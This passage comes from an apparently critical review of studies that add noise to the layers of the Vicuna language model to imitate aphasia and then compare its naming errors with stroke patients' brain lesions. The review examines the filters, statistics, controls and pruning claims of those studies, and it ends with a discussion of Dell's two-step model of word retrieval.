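The July study used a different grid, with noise levels from 1.1 to 2.0 and extents up to 100%. Yang and colleagues also repeated every condition 50 times with different random units and noise, for 200,000 damaged models in total. Some sets of units may be more important than others, so with a single random draw per condition, a difference between two neighbouring conditions could be due to chance. Averages over hundreds of conditions are more reliable.

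Fridriksson and colleagues then removed the conditions that they considered uninformative. A condition dropped out if it met any of three criteria:

- Fewer than 2% of the answers were wrong.
- More than 95% of the profile was no response.
- The entropy of the errors was below 0.4 bits.

Entropy measures how evenly the errors are spread across the types. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all types, where p is the share of errors of a given type. Entropy is 0 if all the errors are of one type and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The cut-off of 0.4 bits corresponds to a split of about 92% to 8% between two types.

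These filters left 1,987 conditions for picture naming and 2,228 for the sentence test. If both tests began with the full grid, the team discarded about 70% of it. The preprint gives only the totals, so it is unclear how many discarded models were nearly perfect and how many had collapsed.

The entropy rule is strict on a ten-item test. It excludes a model that makes only one mistake, because a single mistake can only be of one type. It also excludes a model that makes five mistakes if all of them are semantic. But it keeps a model that gives no response nine times and an unrelated word once, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

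Some filtering makes sense, because a model with a perfect score has no errors to compare. But the filters also remove some models that resemble real patients. At least one of the 278 patients in the July study, who come from the same archive, gave no response to any of the 175 pictures. Because of the filters, the comparison with brain damage applies only to models that fail in a mixture of ways.

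### More damage, different errors

The model's errors change as the damage increases. Fridriksson and colleagues report that with 10–20% of a layer affected and little noise, the model still gets nearly everything right. At 30–50%, semantic and unrelated errors become the most common mistakes. At 60–90%, the model increasingly gives no response, as people with severe aphasia do.

The July study includes examples of the errors between these extremes. It numbers the layers from 0 to 39, while the preprint numbers them from 1 to 40.

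| Picture | Answer | Type of error | Layer | Extent | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peas | corn | Semantic | 4 | 10% | 1.4 |
| pen | pencil | Mixed | 0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| pear | pair | Formal | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| tractor | ideas | Unrelated | 10 | 50% | 1.4 |
| tractor | sassd | Neologism | 23 | 40% | 2.0 |

To put all their conditions on one scale, Yang and colleagues calculated severity by multiplying the extent of the damage by the noise level. Accuracy on the 158 pictures fell from 96.5% at the mildest setting to 0.6% at the most severe. It fell to 50% at a severity of 0.73, equivalent to adding noise of about σ = 1.5 to half of a layer's units. By this measure, about a quarter of the combinations of extent and noise in the February grid are severe enough to halve the model's accuracy.

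The heaviest damage replaces real words, but it is less certain whether silence or invented words mostly take their place. In one part of the July study, silence dominates at the highest noise levels, as in the February preprint. In another, silence peaks at intermediate severity and then declines as invented words become dominant. The two descriptions rely on different averages, and the second analysis includes damage to entire layers, which the February grid leaves out.

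Ideally, a model of aphasia declines gradually as damage increases, but gradual decline isn't specific to language. Any system that chooses among ranked alternatives will tend to pick a close alternative when the disturbance is small and an arbitrary one when it is large. The sequence from "corn" to "ideas" to "sassd" shows that words related in meaning lie close together in the model's computations, but not that the model stores or retrieves words the way a brain does.

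### Which layers matter most

The February preprint and the later studies report different results for early layers. In the preprint, Fridriksson and colleagues found layers 1–5 relatively robust and suggest that these layers are redundant or less critical for the tests. In the July study, which used heavier noise and 50 repetitions, the early layers were the most vulnerable. Average accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last. In the November study, which used a slightly different prompt and all 175 pictures, accuracy was about 25% for the first six layers and about 80% for the last.

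The later result is easier to explain because each layer works on the output of the one before it. A fault in the first layer passes through 39 more layers, each processing numbers unlike any it received in training, while a fault in the last layer affects only the final step. The later result also rests on far more data, although both later studies come from the same group and use the same kind of noise.

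Part of the disagreement may come from the different noise ranges. More than half of the noise levels in the February grid are at or below 1.0, while the July grid starts at 1.1. Early layers might tolerate light noise well but collapse under heavy noise. This could explain both findings, but only if their advantage at low noise were large enough to outweigh the collapse in the February averages. The task could matter too, since damaging the first layers during picture naming also disrupts the model's early processing of the image.

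Semantic errors peak when damage hits the middle of the model. The peak falls at about layers 8–20 in the February preprint and at about layers 17–29 in the July study when half of each layer's units were affected. Fridriksson and colleagues connect their peak with earlier evidence that middle layers represent abstract meaning, which would explain why damage there produces errors of meaning.

A simpler explanation may be that semantic errors peak in the middle layers because the damage there is moderate. Moderate damage produces semantic errors, while with less damage the model gets the word right, and with more it produces nonsense or nothing. If the same noise does severe harm in early layers and slight harm in late ones, it will do moderate harm in the middle layers. Semantic errors would then peak there even if every layer did the same job.

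In the November study, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the candidates for the first token of each answer. Their measure, spectral flatness, is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1 when every candidate has the same amount. It averaged 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, 0.70 for no response and 0.83 for neologisms. The error types followed the same order whether the damage was in early, middle or late layers. A given amount of noise changed the flatness more in some layers than in others, but at a given flatness the model made much the same errors wherever the damage was.

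That favours the simpler explanation, at least for broad groups of layers. In patients, by contrast, the type of error depends on both the location and severity of the damage. To show something similar in the model, a researcher would have to compare layers at noise levels that give equal accuracy, and find that damage to some layers still produces more semantic errors. Testing whether damage can isolate more specific mechanisms would require methods that target parts smaller than a layer.

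### Why errors of sound are scarce

The damaged model differed most clearly from the patients in making far fewer phonemic errors, such as "sheeb" for "sheep". Fridriksson and colleagues consider whether the model encodes sound more robustly than people do, but their other explanation, that the model doesn't build words out of speech sounds, is more convincing.

A person who names a sheep first selects the word and then puts its sounds, "sh", "ee" and "p", in order. Damage to the second step can leave the right word with one sound out of place. Vicuna chooses from about 32,000 tokens, which were built by merging frequent combinations of letters, without any information about pronunciation. A common word may be a single token, which the model produces whole or not at all. The model therefore has no separate step for ordering sounds that damage could disrupt.

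The July study shows that the shortage is mainly of formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target. Patients made an average of 20 formal errors and 7 semantic errors in 175 answers. In the model, formal errors peaked at about 3.5% of answers when averaged over all layers, and at 8.4% in the most susceptible layer. Patients whose errors were mostly formal made them on about 38% of the pictures.

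Invented words reached about 77% of answers at some settings, and some resembled the target. The researchers concluded in July that the model has some phonemic structure but cannot use it to find real words that sound like the target. In November they made the stronger claim that models of this kind lack phonological encoding entirely.

Spelling could account for both observations. English letters correspond roughly to sounds, so a model that gets half the tokens of a word right will often produce a string that also sounds half right. The preprint's scoring is more likely to count such strings because it includes shared letters as well as shared sounds. But "cough" and "dough" look alike and do not rhyme, which a system that has only the spelling cannot detect directly.

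In the July study's example of a formal error, the model wrote "pair" for a picture of a pear. If a patient said "pair" aloud, the clinician would hear the correct answer.

Word length offers a better test than single examples. Patients produce more distorted words when the target is long, presumably because there are more sounds to get wrong. In November, Yang and colleagues found no such relationship in the model, which was instead more likely to produce no output or an unrecognisable string when the word was long. This supports the view that the model's near misses have a different source from the patients'. The researchers propose testing their explanation by adding a component trained on speech sounds to a model. If they are right, the model should begin to make formal errors on the same words as patients do. Finding this pattern in a model trained only on text would weaken their explanation.

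For BLUM, the shortage means that the model can't provide a balanced test of the two language pathways, because it makes many errors associated with the ventral stream and few that clearly belong to the dorsal stream. This divergence is informative about the model, but it also limits the method, since the comparison with human brain damage has the fewest errors to draw on for the dorsal stream's main function. Fridriksson and colleagues describe the divergence as informative and not as a limitation.

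### When the model says nothing

Silence is the most common error in both patients and damaged models, but the causes may differ. Many people with aphasia who can't name a picture recognise the object and may know what it is for. They are trying to name it but can't find the word. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that a damaged model may produce nothing because its probabilities have collapsed or because it fails to start generating text.

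The flatness scores show that the probabilities of the model's leading candidates are far more even when it gives no response than when it makes a semantic error, and closer to those behind a neologism. Since the program always takes the most probable token, a tiny difference in probability can decide whether the output is blank or begins with a random fragment. The difference between silence and a neologism such as "sassd" may therefore mean little in the model, though the two would suggest different problems in a patient.

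In November, Yang and colleagues also compared the most frequent error on each picture. For 117 of the 175 pictures, it was no response for both the patients and the model. For another 45, the patients' most frequent error was a nonword, a formal error or a neologism, while the model's was still no response. A patient with partial damage to the process that assembles sounds can produce part of a word. The researchers argue that the model has no such process that could partly fail, so it tends to give no response where a patient would distort the word.

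This complicates the scoring because 20% silence counts as the same evidence about the brain in the symptom-to-lesion model, whether it comes from a patient or from Vicuna. It also makes early-layer damage hard to interpret. If damage to layer 1 makes the model silent, the layer might be essential for finding words, or the noise might have corrupted the computation in every later layer. A clinician would separate these cases by testing abilities other than naming, such as matching a spoken word to a picture. Both tests in the February study require the model to produce a word, so they cannot distinguish a specific problem with finding words from a loss of nearly all ability.

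### Would the method find layers to remove?

Fridriksson and colleagues propose using the layer results to decide which layers to compress. If damaging a layer has little effect and doesn't produce errors that correspond to human lesions, engineers might remove the layer (pruning) or store its weights less precisely (quantization). They suggest early layers as possible candidates and would preserve middle layers if damaging those proves to have severe effects. Each of Vicuna's layers holds roughly 320 million weights, so removing five would shrink the model by about 12%.

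Pruning research, by contrast, tends to find deeper layers more dispensable. In a 2025 paper, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers from open language models and found that the deeper layers, except the very last, could often be removed with the least harm. Xin Men and colleagues, also in 2025, ranked layers by how much each changes the numbers passing through it, and found many of the more dispensable ones deep in the model. The later South Carolina studies fit this pattern, since damage did the most harm in early layers and the least in late ones. On the current evidence, engineers who pruned the first five layers because of the February result would probably remove the wrong ones.

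The agreement between the noise and pruning results is only suggestive, however, because noise and pruning do different things. In simplified form, each layer takes a list of numbers x and passes on x + f(x), where f(x) is the layer's own contribution. Pruning removes f(x), so x passes on unchanged. Noise makes f(x) wrong, and often larger, so even a layer that contributes little of value could do great harm when noisy. A layer that withstands heavy noise is therefore a reasonable candidate for removal, but a layer that doesn't may or may not be needed.

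Noise is a fairer test for quantization because storing a weight with fewer digits changes it by a small amount, much as low noise does. If early layers tolerate light noise, engineers might be able to store them at lower precision even though they could not remove them. The February grid, which includes noise levels from 0.1 to 1.0, provides more evidence about this than the July and November studies, which provide little because they used heavy noise.

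Another limitation is that the team damages only one layer at a time. Two layers may each be dispensable because the other performs the same function, in which case removing both would harm the model's performance. An engineer who wants to prune several layers has to test removing them together.

The clinical tests don't cover much of what people use language models for. Fridriksson and colleagues make a similar complaint about existing benchmarks, pointing out that models can lose 40% of their layers and keep their score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while their ability to predict ordinary text gets steadily worse. A model that has lost the same layers might also still be able to name objects such as sheep and pears. The two clinical tests have 185 items with short answers, and none would show that a pruned model could no longer write a program or follow a long argument. Requiring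 errors to correspond to human lesions doesn't fix this, because a layer could be useful for something that the tests don't measure or that brains do differently.

The preprint leaves developing a pruning method to future work. A fair trial would remove the layers that BLUM marks as dispensable from one copy of a model, and remove the same number from another copy using an ordinary pruning measure such as Men's. It would then test both copies on a broad set of tasks, including predicting ordinary text. There would be a practical reason to consult the stroke data only if the first copy did better.

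## Comparing the model's errors with patients' brain damage

The regressions predict a brain lesion from Vicuna's errors. Because Vicuna has no brain, nobody can check this prediction directly, so Fridriksson and colleagues compared it with patients' real lesions. For every damaged model that passed their filters, they found the patients whose errors were most like the model's and tested whether these patients' lesions resembled the predicted lesion more than randomly chosen patients' lesions did.

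### The procedure, with a small example

Each comparison has four steps.

1. The researchers get a predicted lesion by entering the damaged model's error profile into the 24 regressions, this time fitted to all the patients who took that test.
2. They find the five patients whose error profiles are nearest to the model's, and average these patients' actual lesion loads region by region.
3. They calculate the correlation between the predicted lesion and this average across the 24 regions. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly from region to region, and 0 if they are unrelated.
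4. They pick five patients at random, average their lesions, correlate the average with the same prediction, and repeat this 2,000 times to get a baseline.

"Nearest" means the smallest Euclidean distance. The researchers subtract the model's share of each error type from the patient's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

This example uses invented numbers, with three error types, four regions and groups of two patients instead of five. The damaged model makes semantic errors on 30% of the pictures and phonemic errors on 5%, and gives no response to 15%.

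| | Semantic | Phonemic | No response | Distance from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – |
| Patient A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Patient B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Patient C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Patient D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Patients A and B are the nearest. Suppose that one of the random draws happens to pick C and D.

| Region | Predicted from the model's errors | Average of A and B | Average of C and D |
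|---|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal gyrus | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Precentral gyrus | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Middle temporal gyrus | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Angular gyrus | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The prediction correlates at 0.89 with the lesions of A and B, and at 0.71 with those of C and D. If the correlation averages 0.70 across many random pairs from a larger group of patients, matching raises it by 0.19, and this condition counts as a success.

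C and D score fairly well in the example even though their errors are quite unlike the model's. Poorly matched patients also score fairly well in the real data, because strokes that cause aphasia tend to destroy the same parts of the left hemisphere and the regressions keep every prediction close to the average lesion. A high correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how high random patients score.

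Correlation also doesn't depend on the total amount of damage. Doubling every number in the predicted column would still give 0.89. The comparison tests only whether the prediction places more damage in the right regions than in others.

Using five patients is a compromise. With fewer, the average would depend too much on individual strokes, and with more, it would blend different kinds of aphasia. Fridriksson and colleagues concede that matching patients or measuring similarity differently might change the results, but they report results only for groups of five.

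Their distance measure also gives a lot of weight to silence, the most common error. Suppose a damaged model makes 10% semantic errors, makes no phonemic errors and is silent on 40% of the pictures. A patient with no semantic errors, 10% phonemic errors and 40% silence is 0.14 away from the model. A patient with 10% semantic errors, no phonemic errors and 60% silence is 0.20 away. The patient who makes errors of sound counts as the better match, although the model makes only errors of meaning when it does answer. Dividing each share by how much it varies among patients would reduce this problem, but the team used the raw shares.

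### Results on the two tests

| | Picture naming | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions compared | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Conditions above the random baseline | 1,333 (67.1%) | 1,522 (68.3%) |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |

If patients with similar errors were no better a match than random patients, they would beat that baseline about half the time by chance. They beat it about two thirds of the time. In the other 654 naming conditions and 706 sentence conditions, random patients matched as well or better.

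According to the preprint's abstract, the predictions were "above chance in 67% of picture naming conditions". This counts every condition that beat the baseline, however small the margin, so it doesn't mean that 67% of the conditions were statistically significant on their own. Fridriksson and colleagues calculated a p-value for each condition, which was the share of the 2,000 random groups that correlated better with the prediction than the matched patients did. They don't report how many of these p-values were below the usual threshold of 0.05.

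Individual conditions varied enormously. The preprint illustrates this with four of them.

| Test | Layer | Extent | Noise (σ) | Correlation with matched patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 25 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Naming | 33 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Sentences | 8 | 80% | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Sentences | 28 | 80% | 1.3 | 0.21 |

These examples don't show that layer 25 is more brain-like than layer 33. The team picked them to illustrate strong and weak matches, and doesn't report the success rate for each layer. Its proposal to prune layers whose errors don't correspond to human lesions would require those rates.

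On the naming test, the mean gain is much smaller than the median gain, so some conditions must have done far worse than the baseline. Half of the conditions gained 0.073 or more, so the 67.1% that beat the baseline gained at least 0.054 on average. For the overall mean to be only 0.013, the remaining conditions must have fallen short by at least 0.071 on average. The average loss when matching did worse than the baseline was therefore at least 30% larger than the average gain when it did better.

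Fridriksson and colleagues describe the match as "substantially stronger" on the sentence test than on picture naming. But the success rates and median gains are nearly the same on both tests. The difference is mostly in the mean gain, which is lower on naming because of severe failures. The team suggests that a sentence narrows the range of plausible answers, while naming a picture can go wrong at several stages, from recognising the object to assembling the sounds of its name. They infer that errors on the sentence test reflect brain anatomy more directly. This is hard to reconcile with the human regressions, which predicted damage to the best-predicted regions less accurately from the sentence test than from naming.

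### Why random patients might also beat the baseline

Half may be too low a benchmark. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a set of fairly high correlations often has a long tail of low values that pulls the mean below most of the set. Suppose that of ten random groups, seven correlate with the prediction at 0.8 and three at 0.5. The mean is 0.71, and 70% of the groups are above it. That is higher than the success rate the team reports, even though these groups weren't matched on errors.

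Whether this affected the results depends on how the team summarised the 2,000 random correlations for each condition. The preprint doesn't specify whether the baseline is their mean or their median, but the mean seems more likely. In the team's plot, the random values form a narrow band while the matched values spread widely, and the caption attributes the narrowness partly to averaging. (The difference in width is no evidence for the method. Each matched value comes from one group of five, and single random groups would also spread widely.)

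This problem would produce a clearly positive median gain and a mean gain close to zero, as seen in the naming results. If the baseline is a mean, random groups would have an average gain of zero over the long run, however skewed the correlations are, so the mean gain is a safer guide than the percentage of successes. The mean gain is tiny on the naming test, at 0.013, and more convincing on the sentence test, at 0.071.

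The team also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each gain as well as its direction. Both tests gave very small p-values. The Wilcoxon test assumes that gains would be symmetrical around zero if matching had no effect, so lopsided correlations could make its result misleading too.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to calculate, for each matched group, the percentage of its 2,000 random groups that it beats. If matching made no difference, these percentages would average 50% whatever the shape of the distribution. The team already has them, because they are the complements of the p-values it calculated for each condition.

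### Thousands of conditions from one model

The main p-values come from a binomial test, which gives the probability of at least the observed number of successes if each condition had a 50% chance of success. For the sentence test, the preprint reports 1.25 × 10⁻⁶⁸, which matches 1,522 successes in 2,228 conditions. For naming, it reports 5.23 × 10⁻²⁴, but 1,333 successes in 1,987 conditions give about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵³. The reported value would fit a success rate of about 61%.

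The text may still contain a number from an earlier version of the analysis. The abstract also gives the sentence result as p < 10⁻⁶¹, which is true but oddly loose for a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁸. The misprinted naming p-value makes that result look weaker than it is, since the correct value is even smaller.

A more serious problem is that neither p-value is reliable. A binomial test assumes that the conditions are independent, like separate coin tosses, but here every condition starts from the same model and uses the same test items and the same 24 regressions. When two damaged models have similar error profiles, the regressions predict similar lesions for them, and the nearest patients are often the same people. The two conditions will then usually succeed or fail together.

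Different conditions on the sentence test can have identical error profiles. With ten answers and seven categories (correct and six types of error), there are 8,008 possible profiles. Only 286 of these are possible if a damaged model's errors are all semantic errors, unrelated errors or failures to respond. If most of the 2,228 conditions contain only these common errors, many profiles must repeat. Two conditions with the same profile have the same predicted lesion and the same nearest patients, so counting both adds no information.

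Because the sentence profiles come in steps of a tenth, many patients will also be tied at the same distance from the model. The preprint doesn't explain how the team chose five patients when more than five were equally close.

It is hard to tell how many independent comparisons the study contains, but the number of patients limits it. The 214 people who took the naming test can form at most 42 groups of five without anyone appearing twice. If the naming results amounted to about 40 independent comparisons, a 67% success rate would mean 27 successes and a p-value of about 0.02. That is respectable evidence, but much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻⁵³.

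Resampling the patients would give a better estimate of the uncertainty. This means drawing a new set of 214 from the original set with repeats allowed, refitting the regressions, rerunning all the comparisons and seeing how much the success rate changes. Damaging other language models would also help, and Fridriksson and colleagues list their reliance on a single model as a limitation. They also cite the consistency of the results across nearly 2,000 conditions as a strength, but most of that consistency could come from testing nearly the same thing many times.

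### Would invented error profiles pass?

Even if the statistics were perfect, it would be unclear what a success shows about the language model. The comparison uses only the shares of Vicuna's answers that fall into the six error types. A short program could take the right answer to each picture, replace it with a related word 30% of the time and print nothing 20% of the time. It would get the same predicted lesion, the same five patients and the same correlation as a damaged Vicuna with the same shares, even though it processes no language.

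That matters because there is good reason to expect many error profiles to pass the test, since both sides of the comparison come from the same patients. The regression estimates the typical lesion of people who make certain errors. Averaging the lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors, which statisticians call nearest-neighbour regression, is another way to estimate the same thing. As long as people's errors help predict their lesions, the two estimates should usually agree better than the regression agrees with a random group. The language model only determines the error profile at which the researchers compare them.

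Suppose a researcher fits a formula that predicts people's weight from their height, then enters the height of a 190-centimetre bookcase. Five people about that tall will probably have an average weight closer to the formula's result than five people chosen at random will. This confirms that taller people tend to weigh more, but the researcher hasn't learned anything about bookcases.

In its preprint, the team describes the alignment as an empirical finding that the method doesn't guarantee. The team argues that if the model's errors were arbitrary or unrelated to human language, projecting them into brain regions would fail or would give predictions that pointed to no particular anatomy.

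A good success rate suggests that many of Vicuna's error profiles fall in a range where the patients' errors are informative about their lesions. An error profile can be so strange that no patient comes close to it, such as one in which 90% of the answers are mixed errors. The regressions would then have to extrapolate far beyond the data, even the five nearest patients would have very different errors, and the two estimates might well disagree.

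However, being in that range is a much weaker property than failing the way a human brain does, and the bookcase has it too. The projection also can't fail outright, because a linear regression returns a number for any input. To show that the two sets of profiles are comparable, the preprint overlays the model's mix of errors on the patients' for each test. The plots look broadly similar, but they summarise many profiles at once, so they could look similar even if few individual profiles did.

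The obvious check is to run the same comparison on invented profiles, but Fridriksson and colleagues report no such test. One version would shuffle the error labels in each of Vicuna's profiles, so that 30% semantic errors and 5% unrelated errors might become 5% semantic and 30% unrelated. This would keep the overall accuracy and the spread of errors, and remove only the information about which types of error the model makes. If the shuffled profiles also beat the baseline in about 67% of conditions, we would learn nothing specific about Vicuna from the result. If they did so much less often, the team's interpretation would be far stronger.

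To estimate an upper limit, the researchers could leave out one real patient at a time, predict that person's lesion from the errors, and compare the prediction with the five nearest remaining patients. Vicuna's 67% would look impressive if the success rate for real patients were 70% and the shuffled profiles did worse, but Vicuna would look much less like a patient if the rate for real patients were 95%. Both checks use data the team already has and would take little computing.

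The team could fit the regressions to half of the patients and look for the nearest patients in the other half, so that nobody influenced both sides of the comparison. That would be good practice, but of limited use. The five nearest patients are only about 2% of the 214 used to fit the naming regressions, so their direct influence on most predictions is probably small. The larger problem would remain, because errors and lesions are related in the same way in both halves. The lesion predicted from the model's errors would still resemble those of new patients with similar errors, even if the model had nothing else in common with them.

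Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. The team writes in the preprint's introduction that if damaging a component of a model leads to errors unlike any human deficit, the component doesn't process language as biological systems do. A low correlation in this test isn't evidence that a component processes language differently. In the naming example with a correlation of 0.08, the regression and the average of the five nearest patients disagreed about which lesion usually accompanies those errors. Perhaps no patient made errors much like the model's, or perhaps the five patients did but had unusual strokes. In the second case, a real patient with the same errors would also have failed the test.

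### The two-stream test

The team also tested whether semantic (meaning) errors and phonemic (sound) errors lead to different predicted lesions, as the two-pathway account of language suggests. For each condition, the researchers averaged the predicted damage across the ventral (meaning) regions and subtracted the average across the dorsal (sound) regions. A higher result means relatively more ventral damage. They then ranked the conditions by their balance of semantic and phonemic errors and compared the 200 most semantic with the 200 most phonemic.

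| | Picture naming | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ventral minus dorsal damage | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| Difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) | 1.37 | 3.38 |
| p-value | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The difference was in the expected direction on both tests. To get the p-values, the researchers shuffled the 400 conditions between the two groups 50,000 times. A p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is about the smallest possible with that many shuffles, so essentially none produced a difference as large as the real one.

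The differences in damaged brain tissue are small, at 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of lesion load, but they are large in standard deviations because one standard deviation is only about 2 percentage points. Comparing the two ends of a ranking also makes a difference look larger than it would across all conditions. Fridriksson and colleagues call this comparison a sensitivity analysis, which normally supports a main analysis, but they report no result for the full set of conditions.

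The "phonemic-dominant" conditions are only the most phonemic that this model produced, and it produced few phonemic errors. Some of the 200 may have ranked highly mainly because they contained hardly any semantic errors. The result also shows only that the semantic group had more predicted ventral damage relative to dorsal damage than the phonemic group did. Both groups could still have had more predicted damage in dorsal regions than in ventral ones.

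The main weakness is that the result follows almost automatically from the regressions. Because the regressions are linear, the difference between average ventral and dorsal damage is itself a weighted sum of error shares. Suppose that the weight in this sum is +0.05 for semantic errors and −0.10 for phonemic errors (invented figures). If the semantic group has 25 percentage points more semantic errors and 13 points fewer phonemic errors, and the other error types are equal, the difference between the groups is:

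(0.25 × 0.05) + (0.13 × 0.10) = 0.0255

This is close to the real result for naming. The error shares come from the language model, but the researchers choose the groups so that these shares differ. The weights, which link errors of meaning to ventral damage and errors of sound to dorsal damage, come entirely from patients. Any collection of profiles sorted this way, even randomly generated ones, would give a difference in the same direction unless the other errors happened to cancel it out.

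Fridriksson and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise caution. The patients' errors already reflect the two streams, so the pattern in the predicted lesions may be "inherited from the training data" and may not reflect how the language model is organised. They reply that the model's errors still have enough structure to project meaningfully into a map of the brain. But the problem with invented profiles applies here too, since any profile with a mixture of errors can be projected.

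This caution is missing from the abstract, which presents the two-stream pattern as one of the main results. The conclusion is more careful. It describes the pattern as consistent with the organisation "learned from human patients" and leaves open whether the model is organised similarly. The team proposes testing this by running the mapping in reverse, from patients' errors to damage in the model. If patients with trouble with meaning consistently matched damage to one set of layers, and patients with trouble with sound matched damage to another, the human regressions couldn't have produced the pattern, because the reverse mapping doesn't use them.

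### Comparing the errors directly

Checking whether a damaged language model makes errors like a patient's doesn't require a map of the brain. The matching procedure already measures the distance between each damaged model and its nearest patients. The preprint doesn't report these distances, which would be informative, especially alongside the distances between patients.

The paper does report a simpler comparison on the ten items of the sentence test. Of the 410 patients in the archive, 88 (21%) had the same number of correct answers and the same number of each type of error as at least one damaged model. The share may be higher among patients who could have matched, since some of the 410 lacked the transcripts needed to sort their errors.

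Exact matches between patients and models are fairly easy to get with only ten items. The team created 7,200 damaged models, nearly as many as there are possible profiles, although the models' profiles overlap heavily. A patient who gets everything right matches an undamaged model, and one who never responds matches a model that has collapsed. The matches would mean more if they included many patients with mixed errors, but the preprint shows only a selection of them.

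The matches also don't account for which items went wrong, so a patient and a model that each make three semantic errors count as identical even if they fail on different questions and give different wrong answers. Roger Newman-Norlund, a co-author, told Europa Press that language models make errors of language, cognition and comprehension very similar to those of humans. Error counts from two tests of word production can't support such a broad claim. A stronger case would require evidence that the model and a given patient have trouble with the same words.

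## Reproducing the naming errors of individual patients

Researchers can also work from patient to model, starting with one patient and looking for damage that makes a model produce the same mix of errors. Psychologists have done this since the 1990s with small networks built for the purpose. The best known is Gary Dell's, which is a useful standard for judging attempts to do the same with a large language model.

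### Dell's two-step model

Dell's network has three levels of units, which stand for features of meaning at the top, words in the middle and speech sounds at the bottom. Connections run both ways between neighbouring levels. *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production* (Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues, 2003) describes a version with only six words. Each word connects to ten features of meaning, and related words such as "cat" and "dog" share three of them.

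To name a picture of a cat, the program switches on the ten features of "cat" and lets the activation spread in small steps of time. At each step it updates every unit by the same rule:

new activation = (1 − d) × old activation + sum of (weight × neighbour's old activation) + noise

Here d is the decay rate, the share of its activation that a unit loses at each step. The random noise grows with a unit's activation but affects even inactive units. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* (Martin and Dell, 2019) gives 0.04 for every weight and 0.6 for d as the values that imitate an unimpaired speaker. With these settings, the model names 97% of pictures correctly and makes semantic errors on 2% and mixed errors on 1%.

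Suppose each of the ten features starts with an activation of 10 (an invented figure). After one step, ignoring noise, the unit for "cat" has received 10 × 0.04 × 10 = 4. The unit for "dog" has received 3 × 0.04 × 10 = 1.2, through the three shared features. After eight steps the program selects the most active word, which completes the first stage of retrieval. It then gives that word a jolt of activation, runs for another eight steps and selects the most active sounds.

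A mistake in the first step produces a wrong word, such as "dog". A mistake in the second step usually produces a nonword, such as "cag", but can by chance produce a real word, such as "mat". Because activation also flows backwards, the sounds of "cat" excite other words that contain them before the program has chosen a word. "Rat" gets support from both the meaning and the sounds of "cat", which is how Dell explains why people make more mixed errors than chance would predict.

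In *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*, Dell et al. (1997) imitated the naming errors of 21 patients by changing the connection weight and the decay rate throughout the network. Critics objected that some patients seem to have trouble with only one of the two steps. In *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production*, Foygel and Dell (2000) therefore kept decay fixed and used separate weights for the connections between meanings and words (s) and between words and sounds (p).

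In the example, lowering s from 0.04 to 0.01 cuts the input to "cat" from 4 to 1 and the input to "dog" from 1.2 to 0.3, so the lead of "cat" shrinks from 2.8 to 0.7. The noise doesn't shrink in proportion, so the model selects "dog" more often. A patient who says many wrong words but no nonwords probably has a low s. Many nonwords and formal errors with few semantic errors suggest a low p.

Fitting the model to a patient means finding the values of s and p that bring the model's proportions of responses closest to the patient's. The proportions of the six response types must add up to 100%, so two parameters have to account for five independent proportions. The model cannot produce most conceivable error profiles, so it can fail to fit a patient.

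Myrna Schwartz, Dell and colleagues fitted the model to a large series of patients in 2006, and it explained 94.4% of the variance in their response proportions, according to slides from the Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute (MRRI, 2016). This fit is impressive but partly easy to achieve, because patients differ far more in how many pictures they name correctly than in how many mixed errors they make. A model that gets only the overall severity right therefore already explains much of the variance.

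### What a good fit established

Dell's critics doubted that such fits are good evidence about the mind. Ruml and Caramazza argued in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* that the 1997 model fitted the patients' data poorly, and that its claims would not follow even if the fit were good. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) replied in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language* that this view was completely inconsistent with how psychologists use models.

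Three years later, Ruml and colleagues tested 50 Italian patients and found that every version of the model missed important features of their errors. They also removed the backward flow of activation from Foygel and Dell's version, and it fitted the patients just as well. The fit therefore could not show that activation flows backwards in people, which had been one of the model's main claims.

A better test is to fit the model on one task and predict another without adjusting it. Repeating a spoken word also requires the step from word to sounds, so p should matter for repetition and s should not. *A case-series test of the interactive two-step model of lexical access* used the values fitted to 65 patients' naming errors to predict their repetition errors. Martin and Dell count repetition among the model's successes.

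Martin and Dell also tested a prediction about how delay affects naming. They slowed the model down so that a delay would matter. In this version, extra time helps when connections are weak, because activation builds up slowly, and hurts when decay is fast, because activation leaks away. They asked people with aphasia to name pictures either one second or five seconds after each picture disappeared. Of the 27 whose results they analysed, three did significantly better after the longer delay and three did significantly worse. One or two such differences would be expected by chance.

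The table compares one patient who improved with the slowed model after Martin and Dell had lowered s and p for him or her.

| | Correct | Semantic | Formal | Mixed | Unrelated | Nonword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, 1 second | 56% | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Model, 8 steps | 57% | 2% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Patient, 5 seconds | 73% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
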